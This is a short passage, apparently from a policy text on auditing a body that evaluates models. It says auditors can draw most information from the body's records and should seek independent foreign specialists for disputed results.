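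The auditor's staff could collect most of this from the body's records even if they could not test a model themselves. They would need outside help with the disputed results, preferably from specialists in another country who have not worked with the evaluators they are judging.
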